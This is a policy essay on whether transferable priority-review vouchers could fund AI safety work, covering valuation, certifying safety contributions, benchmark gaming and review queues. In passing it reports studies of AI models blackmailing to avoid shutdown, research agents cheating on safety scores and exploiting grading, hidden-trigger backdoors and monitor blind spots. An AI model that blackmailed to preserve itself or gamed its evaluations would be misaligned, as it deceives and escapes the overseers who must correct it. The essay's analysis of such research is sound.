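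As with a drug, the extra days effectively come at the end, when sales are highest. But a successor may replace a model before its sales peak. If sales take six months to peak and the successor arrives after four, the gain in the starting case falls from $1.6 billion to about $1.4 billion.

AI models differ from drugs mainly in their short product lives. In the earlier example of a drug with a fixed patent date, about three-fifths of the gain came from receiving 12 years of profits sooner. An AI model might last six months before its developer replaces it, and at $10 billion a year it would bring in about $5 billion in that time. Receiving that $5 billion 60 days sooner is worth only about $80 million at a 10 percent annual discount rate. Nearly all the value comes from extra days on sale before the model is replaced. Sixty extra days would lengthen a six-month selling life by a third, while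 four extra months lengthen a 12-year one by about 3 percent.

The price of an AI voucher would be harder to predict than that of a drug voucher. A drug company can estimate years ahead what a blockbuster will earn, but an AI developer may not know how much better its next model is until it finishes training it. The developer would therefore want to buy a voucher at the last moment, and the FDA's rule that holders give 90 days' notice would not work for a wait of only 60 days. A university or startup deciding whether to begin a safety project would also have to guess whether the review, and therefore the reward, would still exist when the project ended.

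The small number of buyers would also make the price unstable. Suppose only three developers are interested, with revenues of $50 billion, $25 billion and $5 billion, and the other assumptions in the starting case hold. After costs, a voucher is worth $820 million to the largest, $410 million to the next and $82 million to the smallest. If one voucher is for sale, the largest can buy it for slightly more than $410 million, but if two are for sale, each might sell for only slightly more than $82 million. The largest developer might then buy both to keep its nearest rival from getting one.

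Competition between AI developers could push the price well above these figures. Part of a drug voucher's value comes from beating competitors, and that part would probably be larger in AI. If the leading developers are only a few months apart, a 60-day head start could change which of them has the best model. However, selling that head start would also intensify the race that Amodei's proposals are meant to slow.

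Skipping the wait before a new model can be used in research would also be worth money, through earlier successor models rather than extra sales. If the new model made research 25 percent faster, work that takes 60 days with the old model would take 48, so a 60-day wait would delay the developer by 12 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 30 days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. That finding compares AI help with no AI help, so the gain from one model to the next should be smaller, and 30 days is probably close to the maximum.

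If the successor also adds $10 billion a year, releasing it 12 to 30 days sooner would bring in about $330 million to $820 million before costs, and later models might arrive sooner as well. But the more a new model speeds up research, the more a developer would pay to skip the wait, and the more dangerous skipping it would be.

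## What AI safety work could earn a voucher

The drug voucher program treats FDA approval as proof that a company has earned a voucher. The FDA would review the drug even if vouchers didn't exist, so the program doesn't have to pay for the most expensive part of judging a claim.

No agency approves AI safety techniques. If a research group claimed it could stop models from deceiving their users, there would be no official procedure for checking whether it was right. A government that wanted to award vouchers for AI safety work would therefore also have to create a way to certify that work.

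### Five recent contributions

For any contribution, a government would need to know whether a judge can verify it, whether other developers can use it, whether someone would have done it without the reward, and whether it also makes AI more capable, which could add to the danger. The table gives answers for five contributions from 2025 and 2026.

| Contribution | Can a judge verify it? | Can others use it? | Would it have happened anyway? | Does it speed up capabilities? |
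|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test of dangerous virology skills | Its adoption, yes; its link to real harm, no | Yes, under license | Yes, grants and contracts paid for it | Probably little |
| A way to find a hidden trigger in a model | Yes, if the judge planted the trigger | Yes, if published | Unclear, since a $50,000 prize encouraged it | Possibly, since understanding a model helps to improve it |
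| A disclosure that models resort to blackmail | Yes, by rerunning the scenario | Yes | Yes, the developer published it unrewarded | Probably little |
| A training method that reduces blackmail | Only with tests the developer has not trained on | Probably, though results may differ | Yes, the developer needed it | Probably little |
| Free software that repairs unsafe models | Yes, by running it | Yes | Yes, the developer gave it away | Yes, if someone changes the goal |

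The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's evaluations in their safety documents, and that several developers license them. SecureBio will also build the test into the European Commission's system for assessing models. A judge could confirm this adoption from public records. But Mueller and Donoughe say it is still unclear how test scores relate to real-world risk, and the security nonprofit NTI warns that results also depend on how testers run the model.

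Tests also become outdated quickly. In April 2026 an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52 percent, which SecureBio found was higher than the score of any human expert who had taken the test. The test can still rank models, but it can no longer show when a new one overtakes the experts.

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, and a judge usually can't tell whether an explanation is right. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* describes a contest that avoided this problem. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel built a secret trigger into a model whose weights anyone could download, then offered $50,000 for working out what it was. They knew the trigger, so they could easily check answers, but a tool that finds planted triggers may still miss behavior that nobody planted.

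In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that models from several developers, including its own, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Other researchers could check this. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the scenarios on 21 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* and found that the more knowledgeable ones tended to blackmail or leak information more often. But if such disclosures earned vouchers, a developer could get one by building a model that misbehaves. It would be safer to reward only people who find failures in someone else's model.

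Anthropic then had to fix the problem, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the training methods it has applied to every Claude model since Opus 4.5. The researchers caution that other developers may get different results, because they tested the methods only on Claude models and with Anthropic's own tools. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) published the code for a related method in *Model Spec Midtraining*, so others can try it more easily.

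The software comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). An agent proposes a training method, trains the model for about 30 minutes, receives a score and tries again, for up to 48 hours. Anthropic released the software for others to use on their own models. Of the five contributions, this one could speed up capabilities the most, because someone could replace the safety tests with tests of coding or mathematics.

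Four of the five would almost certainly have happened without a voucher. Vouchers could still be necessary, because a list of completed work can't include projects that nobody started. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) explains why some projects may never start. A company that publishes a safety technique bears the whole cost, while its competitors can copy the technique for free. Volvo gave away the three-point seat belt in 1959 and built a reputation on it, but few companies can count on a similar benefit.

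### How claimants would game a safety score

The simplest rule would award a voucher to anyone who improved a model's score on a recognized safety test by a set amount. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments show what the government might get in return.

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 percent of the time. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples of good behavior in them. Examples that only avoided the misbehavior cut the rate to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasoning cut it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of those cut it to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not improve the model's results in separate audits, which look for many other kinds of misbehavior.

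They also tried training on conversations that did not resemble the test, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. A set of these one twenty-eighth the size of the largest training set improved the test score just as much, and the model trained on it did best in the audits.

A voucher based on the test score would have rewarded both methods equally. The first method could even leave the public worse off, because a model's other faults are harder to notice once it has learned to pass a test. Anthropic had already trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than later models.

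A claimant may not even need to train a model. In the R-Judge test, a model reads records of AI agents at work and picks out the unsafe ones. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches them all, is right about 52.7 percent of the time, and scores 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1), or 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower.

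Claimants would also want to choose the test. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model can look safe because it can't do the task. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, but it was one of the weakest on a science exam and came last at recognizing harmless records in R-Judge.

Some of the safety tests that the field used a few years ago closely tracked general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used a dozen ordinary benchmarks to give each of 26 chat models a general capability score, then checked how closely the models' safety scores followed it. The correlation was 82 percent for ETHICS, which tests ethical knowledge; 81 percent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions; and 79 percent for MT-Bench, which rates the quality of conversations. SAT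 and ACT math scores also correlate at about 82 percent. A developer could therefore have raised these safety scores just by training a bigger model.

More capable models did worse on some other tests. They were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, with a correlation of −67 percent between capability and safety, and they scored worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behavior in text games. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which tests would correlate with capability, so they recommended reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark.

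Newer tests have the same problem. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, found that models that follow instructions better generally also behave more safely. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent test only for risks researchers already know about, 79 percent rely on simple pass-or-fail rates, and only 34 percent state which risks they leave out.

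Chen and colleagues designed their experiment to resist gaming, and an award rule could copy much of it. They compare the same model before and after training, so a bigger model earns no credit. The agents never see the test questions, and a further test stays secret from them entirely. The score is a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test fails to improve. An agent must write up its method before it sees the result, so it can't invent an explanation afterwards.

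These precautions seem to have worked. The best methods also reduced misbehavior on the secret test, in open-ended audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

An award rule would also need to check whether a method makes the model more capable. Chen and colleagues reject methods that make the model less capable but not methods that make it more capable, so a claimant could present a capability gain as a safety gain.

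Even with these protections, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the test, and some hid a step that broke the rules. A company that could earn a $200 million voucher would have much more reason to try all three than these agents, which had no money at stake.

Another problem is that an honest attempt costs little. Each agent costs about $4 an hour in AI fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the computing time for training. Anthropic says that on deception, the agents' methods closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20 percent for the methods of six experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas. If every such improvement could earn a voucher, there would be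 so many claims that the price of a voucher would collapse.

Drug development that earns a voucher is both expensive and easy to verify, because the FDA demands large trials. AI safety work that a benchmark can verify is becoming cheap, so a voucher is a poor reward for it. The expensive work is on problems that nobody can yet measure, so no one has a reliable test for awarding a voucher.

### The drug loopholes in AI research

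Companies have earned drug vouchers for decades-old medicines, and the same could easily happen with safety techniques, since there is no register of them. Of the methods Anthropic's agents proposed for reducing flattery, 98 percent used a technique other researchers had already published, in which a model learns from its own non-flattering answers. The agents improved the technique by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote those answers. A judge would have to decide whether that was a new contribution or a refinement of an old one.

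Since 2017, a tropical disease drug has needed a new clinical study to qualify for a voucher. A similar rule for AI would require a new experiment, but it would exclude very little, because an AI experiment can take half an hour, while a drug trial takes years. So the judge would have to compare the result with the best published method instead of with an untrained model.

In AI, a company often couldn't buy exclusive rights to someone else's work, as KaloBios planned to do with benznidazole, because researchers publish many techniques openly. But it could buy a startup or hire its researchers once their work looked likely to win a voucher. Banning such deals would hurt the early investors who took the risk. A better rule would let the claim to a voucher change hands but require proof that its successive owners had paid for the decisive experiments after the program began.

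Work that a developer needed for its own products would be the hardest to exclude. Anthropic could not sell agents that blackmailed people, so it would have worked on the problem anyway. Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to researchers outside the leading AI companies, who would also be more motivated by the money. Limiting vouchers in the same way would exclude the people best able to test a method on the largest models. The government could instead award a developer a voucher only for what it would not do for itself, such as releasing the code and helping a competitor make the method work.

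Arbel proposes tax credits for safety research, modeled on the Orphan Drug Act. He accepts that companies might relabel capability research as safety research, though he thinks they would not bother for a modest subsidy. He may be right about tax credits, but a voucher worth hundreds of millions of dollars would tempt them much more.

### Three award rules

Congress gave the tropical disease program a fixed list of diseases, and a government could publish a similar list of safety problems with exact requirements for solving each one. Everyone would know the targets in advance, and officials would have little discretion. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024) proposed something similar for the European Union, with a reward for each safety milestone a developer reached.

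Vouchers can work only where someone can describe success precisely. Delaney thinks hardware fits best, such as a device that limits a data center to running models and prevents it from training new ones. The next best fit is AI control, which means keeping a model safe even if it is trying to cause harm. For example, contestants might have to use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches a stronger, deliberately misaligned model with a set reliability and within a set computing budget. But Delaney doubts that anyone could write such a specification for aligning AI with human intentions.

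Lists also go out of date. Delaney points out that interpretability researchers have already moved away from sparse autoencoders, a recent favorite tool, so a prize for improving them would soon have been outdated. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out research priorities for 2026 but invites good proposals that don't match any of its questions. A grantmaker can be that flexible because nobody has a legal right to its money. A law that promised a voucher to everyone who qualified would need a much stricter list.

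An expert panel could reward work that nobody had thought to list. Its judges would need a lot of time, and applicants would learn to tailor their applications to them. Panels are also open to pressure, as the FDA commissioner's pilot showed. When the pilot began, BioCentury noted that it broke with precedent by giving a political appointee a role in choosing participants.

The third option is to award the voucher only after independent researchers have replicated the result or other developers have adopted it. Replication would have exposed the weakness of training on cases like the test, if the replicators had used their own tests. Kutasov and colleagues call for other companies to repeat their work. Adoption is harder to interpret, because a developer might refuse to adopt a good technique to keep a rival from getting a voucher, or adopt a useless one as a favor. Adoption also takes time,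 and a technique might be obsolete before enough companies have used it.

Replication should decide awards for training methods and software. A panel could still choose which kinds of misbehavior matter and write the secret tests, as long as it did so before anyone applied. That would leave the judges much less room to favor a particular claimant. Contributions that nobody can replicate, such as a new theory, would not qualify, and grants would have to fund them.

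### Who could judge

The government's own testers at CAISI are the obvious candidates to judge voucher claims, since they already examine models before release. They also use tests that others have built. For example, they ran ExploitBench on the Chinese model Kimi K3 to measure whether it could turn known software flaws into working attacks. But testers can be fooled, as CAISI found when it searched the records of its past evaluations and discovered agents that had obtained the solutions or exploited the grading. Staff had to confirm each case by hand, and judging voucher claims would add to this work.

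Private organizations could help judge voucher claims, but there are few of them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that "no healthy IVO [independent verification organization] market exists today." ARI would have the government examine developers itself at first. Later, if there were enough private verifiers, the developer would choose one and the government would assign another. The government would always make the final decision. A voucher program could judge claims the same way, and the government's choice of a second verifier would make it less useful for a claimant to pick a lenient one.

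The field is so small that the same organizations would often both submit claims and judge them. SecureBio has the expertise to judge a biological safety test, but it also makes such tests, licenses them to the leading developers and holds government contracts. It has adopted a standard that requires outside evaluators, among other things, to obtain enough access to a model and to disclose what access they had. SecureBio's disclosures help outsiders assess its work but don't remove its financial interest.

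Employees of the leading developers know the most about training methods, but their companies would be the main buyers of vouchers. Developers that hold vouchers or plan to buy them should not have a vote on the panel, because its decisions would affect the price. A developer planning to buy would benefit if the panel approved many claims, since a larger supply lowers the price, and one that already held a voucher would benefit if the panel rejected them.

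AI could do some of the checking. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to read the agents' code and records, but the agents were also Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

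### Whether small groups could wait

Replication would delay payment, and Delaney notes that many researchers are too poor or too cautious to work for years for a chance at a prize. Investors could lend them the money, as they did for moxidectin. Suppose a small group spends $2 million a year for three years and has a one-in-ten chance of earning a $200 million voucher. At a 10 percent discount rate, that chance is worth about $15 million today, so investors could pay the group's $6 million in costs.

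But $200 million would be a huge payment for $6 million of work, and a drug voucher can't be divided to match the size of a contribution. The government could sell one voucher and split the money among 40 contributions, giving each $5 million. The same one-in-ten chance would then be worth less than $400,000 to the group's investors, so they would not fund the work. The scheme would also have become an ordinary cash prize fund, financed by selling a regulatory privilege.

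A proposal posted beneath Delaney's essay shows how such a fund might spread its payments. Ten successive juries would judge each of ten years, and each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done the most to make that year go well, for a total of $1 billion. Later juries could correct the mistakes of earlier ones, and a group could get some of its money before the last jury decided.

Prizes also discourage researchers from sharing early results, since a competitor might use them to finish first. Delaney would offer smaller prizes for partial results and useful failures if the winners publish them, and would combine prizes with grants. SecureBio already depends on grants, including a multiyear one from Coefficient Giving, and earns some income from licenses. Without grants, a small group would have had trouble surviving long enough to claim a voucher.

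A tax credit would pay sooner than a voucher. ARI has proposed one worth 25 percent of what frontier developers spend on security and responsibility research. It would reward spending whether or not the research worked, and a university or nonprofit that doesn't build frontier models would get nothing.

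## Whether AI review could be sped up for some without being weakened

If Congress required review of frontier models before release, set a timetable for it, and found a fair way to decide which safety work earns a voucher, a developer could buy a voucher to have its own model reviewed sooner. The faster review would protect the public less well unless testers examined the model as thoroughly as they would have without the voucher.

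Supporters of vouchers could argue that AI review can be sped up for some models without being weakened. A voucher changes the order in which testers review models, and perhaps how many people work on each, but it doesn't change the tests. The holder's fee covers the extra staff, so the model gets the same scrutiny sooner. The FDA makes the same promise about drugs, and its main complaint has been that it can't always find the right reviewers at short notice. Each step of this argument is less certain for AI than for drugs.

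### Keeping the tests the same

Drug companies know what evidence the FDA requires, but AI developers and the public don't know the equivalent for AI models because the White House has kept its voluntary testing framework secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Outsiders also couldn't tell if testers gave a voucher holder's model an easier examination.

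A hurried team could also run every test on its list, but less thoroughly. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that cheap tests may understate the cyber risks of new models, because results depend on how much computing the testers pay for (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). An AI agent that fails to break into a network in 100 attempts might succeed in 10,000. The think tank IFP says testers also have to try many combinations of tools and instructions to find the most a model can do. They then have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check, for example, whether it solved a problem or found the answer by brute force.

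The rules would have to require a minimum amount of effort as well as specify the tests, for instance by setting a minimum computing budget and a minimum number of days with the model. A voucher could then shorten only the time a model waits for testing to start.

### A queue of five models

Suppose a single team reviews models, each review takes four weeks, and five developers submit models on the same day. If the team reviews them in order, it finishes the fifth after 20 weeks. If the fifth developer uses a voucher, the team reviews that model first and finishes it after four weeks, 16 weeks sooner. Every model still gets four weeks of testing, but the other four each finish four weeks later, so the developers' total wait is unchanged.

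| Week in which the review ends | One team, no voucher | One team, E uses a voucher | Two teams, no voucher | Two teams, E uses a voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Model B | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Model C | 12 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Model D | 16 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Model E | 20 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 36 | 36 |

With one team, the voucher just moves delay from one developer to four others. Total revenue still rises if a week's delay costs E's developer more than it costs the other four on average, which is probably true if that developer is willing to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a voucher. But the other four get nothing for their lost weeks, and whoever earned and sold the voucher has no reason to care about those losses.

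If E's fee pays for a second team, and that team helps with the ordinary queue once it has finished E, nobody loses. E saves 16 weeks, C and D save four weeks each, and A and B finish when they would have anyway. This is the best case for the voucher, but the gain comes entirely from the second team. If the government hired that team without selling priority, the five models' completion times would still add up to 36 weeks. A voucher would then save E's developer eight weeks instead of 16, and it would delay B and D by four weeks each. With five teams, no model would wait and the voucher would be worthless.

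The length of the queue would depend on how many models arrive. If six developers each submitted four models a year, the testers would have 24 reviews, or 96 weeks of work. A single team would fall further behind every year. Two teams would be busy 92 percent of the time, so models would wait whenever several arrived together. With three teams, long waits would be rare.

An extra team of ten would cost about $4.5 million a year, based on IFP's estimate of about $350,000 for the full cost of a technical employee, plus 10 percent for overhead and a further 18 percent for outside contracts and computing. By the earlier estimate, releasing a model 60 days sooner could be worth $820 million to a large developer, so the fee for using one voucher could easily pay for a year of the team's work. But anyone who could set up a mandatory review could also pay for the third team, and then there would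 be almost no queue for voucher holders to skip.

The $4.5 million may also be too low. It includes only about $300,000 for computing, or $24,000 for each of the 13 reviews the team could do in a year. IFP's formula covers all of the testing center's work, much of which needs little computing. The UK institute has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," which suggests that reviews of frontier models would need much more computing.

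### Who would do the reviewing

The fee can pay for extra scrutiny only if there are people to hire. The American testing center CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has about $15 million this year. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund.

| | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) |
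|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | About $15 million, a third of it borrowed | £66 million, before an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Staff | Six small teams | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Grants to outside researchers | None listed among its teams' activities | More than £15 million |
| Can it block a release? | No | No |

The British figures come from the UK institute (AISI) and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't specify how many years the extra £120 million will cover. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

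Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, which suggests that CAISI employs a few dozen people. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the funding gap at about eightfold because it leaves out the loan. Transformer also noted that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

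According to CAISSI's careers page, none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September. IFP thinks the center would need at least $26 million a year to do a basic version of its job and $84 million to do all of it. Transformer reported that a House bill would authorize only $20 million because a procedural rule stopped members from proposing more.

A fee paid when a developer redeems a voucher would therefore arrive too late, since the center would still have to find, vet and train the extra testers. The government could avoid this by charging every large developer a yearly fee and hiring ahead of demand. It could also borrow staff from federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which the Federation of American Scientists wants to act as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government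 restrict other work, so they don't depend on the developers for money. The federation concedes that using them would make each review slower and more expensive.

Fees also make examiners dependent on the developers they examine. ARI proposes that developers pay for private examinations through a fund that the regulator runs. It also proposes rotating examiners regularly and capping the share of an examiner's revenue that can come from any one developer. A cap is hard to apply when only a handful of companies build frontier models. If four developers supplied all of an examiner's revenue, at least one would supply a quarter or more.

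The center's independence is also in doubt. According to its careers page, it reports to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency in the Commerce Department. But two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. As of November the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. According to the Associated Press, some people think closer ties to the president could bring the center more money. Critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry.

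Vouchers might help a little to prevent favoritism. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, complains that the government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 but took no similar action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable. Officials would have less room to favor a company if the law required testers to take models in order of arrival and let developers skip ahead only by using a voucher. The FDA's tradable vouchers work this way, and they caused far less trouble than the commissioner's discretionary ones. However, a fixed queue would limit favoritism even without vouchers.

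### Time as part of the test

The case for vouchers assumes that testers would find the same things in a shorter review. That is reasonable when they are checking for a known danger, such as help with making a particular pathogen, because several people can divide up the questions. It is less reasonable when they are looking for dangers that nobody has described yet, because they use each strange result to choose the next experiment. Suppose testers can share out half the work of a four-week review but must do the other half in sequence. Doubling the staff cuts the review to three weeks, but it would take at least two weeks however many people were added.

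Testers can miss flaws, as the case of Fable 5 shows. CAISI seems to have tested the model shortly before the government took it offline, according to Transformer, but another company found the way around the model's safeguards, according to Sexton. CAISI might not have found the flaw even with more time. A model's weaknesses often emerge when many people with different habits try to break it, which is a reason to release models in stages.

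A delay before release can also protect people when no testing is under way. Sexton would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model before the public does, so that they can fix the security holes it finds. If a voucher shortened that head start, hackers would get the model while more of the holes were still open.

Supporters of vouchers can answer that the law should set fixed lengths for both the testing period and the defenders' head start, so that a voucher shortens only the queue. Nobody learns anything from a model that sits untouched for 16 weeks, so removing that wait doesn't weaken the review. This is the best defense of the scheme, but it holds only while the government employs too few testers to start each review promptly. If reviews already started promptly, a voucher could save time only by shortening the testing.

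### Who buys the speed, and what it does to the race

A drug with large expected sales isn't especially likely to be dangerous, so the FDA has little reason to worry about which company buys a voucher. In AI, the developer that expects the most extra revenue is often the one whose model has improved the most, and a big improvement also makes new dangers likely. A market in vouchers would therefore tend to speed up review most for the models that most need careful review.

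Each model would still have to pass the same tests, so reviewing one sooner would add risk only if the tests missed a danger. Tests do sometimes miss dangers. When they do, the voucher brings the harm forward by up to 16 weeks in the example, and the public has that much less time to prepare. A government could limit this by not allowing vouchers for the most dangerous models, though developers would pay the most to speed those up.

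Vouchers could also intensify the race between developers. In the queue with one team, E's review finishes 16 weeks sooner and each rival's finishes four weeks later. E therefore gains 20 weeks on every rival, which might be enough to put it in the lead. Rivals might respond by submitting unfinished models to hold a place in the queue, or by cutting their own safety testing to submit sooner.

A supporter could reply that the reviews would slow everyone down compared with today, when developers can release models without permission. With one team, the voucher doesn't change the total delay. But the pressure to cut corners comes more from the gaps between competitors than from the industry's average speed, and vouchers widen some gaps at short notice. Adding review teams reduces this effect. With two permanent teams, E gains at most 12 weeks on any rival, and with three, at most eight. A review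 that covers only public release would also let developers use their new models for research while they wait, so the race inside the companies would continue with or without vouchers.

Voucher holders would want reviews to stay slow, because in the example a second permanent team halves the time a voucher saves and a third halves it again. Developers waiting without a voucher would want more testers, and they would usually outnumber the holders. But they would include small companies with little influence, while the holders might be the largest developers in the country. It would be safer for the government to promise to buy vouchers back at a fixed price if the ordinary wait falls below, say, 30 days. Holders would then have little reason to oppose faster reviews, but taxpayers would have to pay for the vouchers if the wait fell that far.

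### What the safeguards would cost

Most of these objections have a remedy, but some remedies would remove much of the voucher's value. To compare them, suppose an ordinary review takes 90 days, including the wait, and a voucher cuts it to 30. The developer saves 60 days, worth $820 million in the earlier example.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Effect on a voucher worth $820 million |
|---|---|---|
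| No review may take less than 45 days | Rushed testing | Falls to $615 million |
| No vouchers for the most dangerous models | Buying speed for the models that need most care | Falls to about $205 million if only modest upgrades qualify |
| Reviewers may stop the clock | Missed surprises | Little, if they would have stopped an ordinary review too |
| A cap on the number of vouchers | A flood of fast reviews | Rises, because vouchers are scarcer |
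| An expiry date | Hoarding, and lobbying by long-term holders | Falls slightly |
| Published transfers and prices | Secret deals | Falls slightly, because rivals learn that a launch is near |
| Vouchers for permits instead of reviews | Any effect on model testing | Perhaps $330 million for a $10 billion data center, if officials can deliver |

Barring dangerous models from using vouchers would lower the vouchers' price the most. Brookings similarly expected that restricting drug vouchers to products that serve public health goals would greatly reduce their price. The exclusion would also be hard to apply, because the government uses the review to find out whether a model is dangerous. A rule applied before the review has to rely on something the developer already knows, such as how much computing it used for training. ARI would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26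 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, but it admits that computing is an imperfect guide to capability.

The government could let any model start on the fast timetable and return it to the ordinary one if early tests found a serious danger. In that case, the holder would get the voucher back to use on another model. The voucher would keep more of its price this way, because the buyer would risk a delay but not the money spent on it.

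Stopping the clock does little harm because a serious problem would delay the model on either timetable. But officials could use an unlimited right to stop the clock as leverage over a company. ARI proposes halting a model's development or release while a dispute about its safeguards is open, and having emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. Sexton also wants a time limit on every decision to block a model. A voucher law could combine these ideas by letting testers stop the clock immediately, provided they publish a reason and a court can review a long halt.

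Capping the number of vouchers protects their price as well as the testers. In the earlier example with three interested developers, a second voucher cut the price from about $410 million to about $82 million. An expiry date would reduce a voucher's value less for AI than for drugs. A company may wait years for a drug that justifies using a voucher, but a frontier developer releases several models a year and would have plenty of opportunities to use one within a two-year limit.

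A 45-day minimum review and a one-in-three chance that the buyer's model turned out to be ineligible would together cut the voucher's value from $820 million to about $410 million. That is still twice the price of a drug voucher, so developers would still have an incentive. However, the drop in value shows that they would pay most for the privileges that weaken the review most. The permit voucher avoids this conflict, but it depends on grid operators and state regulators whom the federal government doesn't control.

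### Simpler ways to raise and spend the money

A voucher takes money from a developer that wants faster review and pays it to someone who has done useful safety work. A government can instead charge for faster review and reward safety work separately, which would give it more choice about each.

| Route | Who pays | Who receives the money | Effect on model reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable voucher | The developer that buys it | Whoever earned the voucher, in one large sum | One model moves ahead of others |
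| Auction of early slots | The winning developer | Anyone the government chooses to fund | One model moves ahead of others |
| Levy on developers | All large developers | Anyone the government chooses to fund | None, or faster reviews if some of it pays for testers |
| Cash prizes | Taxpayers, or a levy | Groups that achieve a result | None |
| Grants | Taxpayers, or a levy | Groups with promising plans | None |

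An auction would raise about as much as a voucher sale, because the same developers would bid for the same head start. One slot sold for $410 million could pay for 82 awards of $5 million each, or nearly five years of the testing center that IFP wants. But the money would come from selling faster review, so an auction would have the same problems with risky models and racing as a voucher. It would also give the government a reason to keep the queue long, since the proceeds would fall if reviews became faster.

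The drug voucher's inventors preferred it to an auction partly because they thought it would win the support of two different groups. An AI voucher is less likely to do that, because many people who want more safety research would object to selling faster releases to fund it.

A levy on revenue would raise money without depending on the review queue. The three developers in the earlier example have revenues of $50 billion, $25 billion and $5 billion, which total $80 billion. A levy of 0.1 percent would raise $80 million a year, nearly enough to fund the full version of the testing center. A levy of 0.5 percent would raise $400 million a year, about as much as an auctioned slot. All developers would pay whether or not reviews were slow, so they would have good reason to press for quicker ones. ARI's thresholds could be used to decide which developers pay.

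Developers would resist a compulsory payment more than an optional purchase. They might pass the cost on to customers, though that effect would be tiny at these rates. They might also cut their own safety budgets, which could matter more. The government could reduce that effect by letting them deduct money they give to independent researchers.

The government would then have to decide how to spend the money. Prizes would need the same judges as vouchers, but the payment could match the size of the contribution. Grants don't depend on proof of success, so they could pay for work that prizes can't reward. The UK institute already gives grants, and a levy could fund a much larger program without a new system for verifying results.

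Governments can also ask for voluntary contributions. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support the institute that houses CAISSI. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new government laboratory for AI and biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. Such gifts are useful, but a testing body that relied on them would have a reason not to upset the companies whose models it tests.

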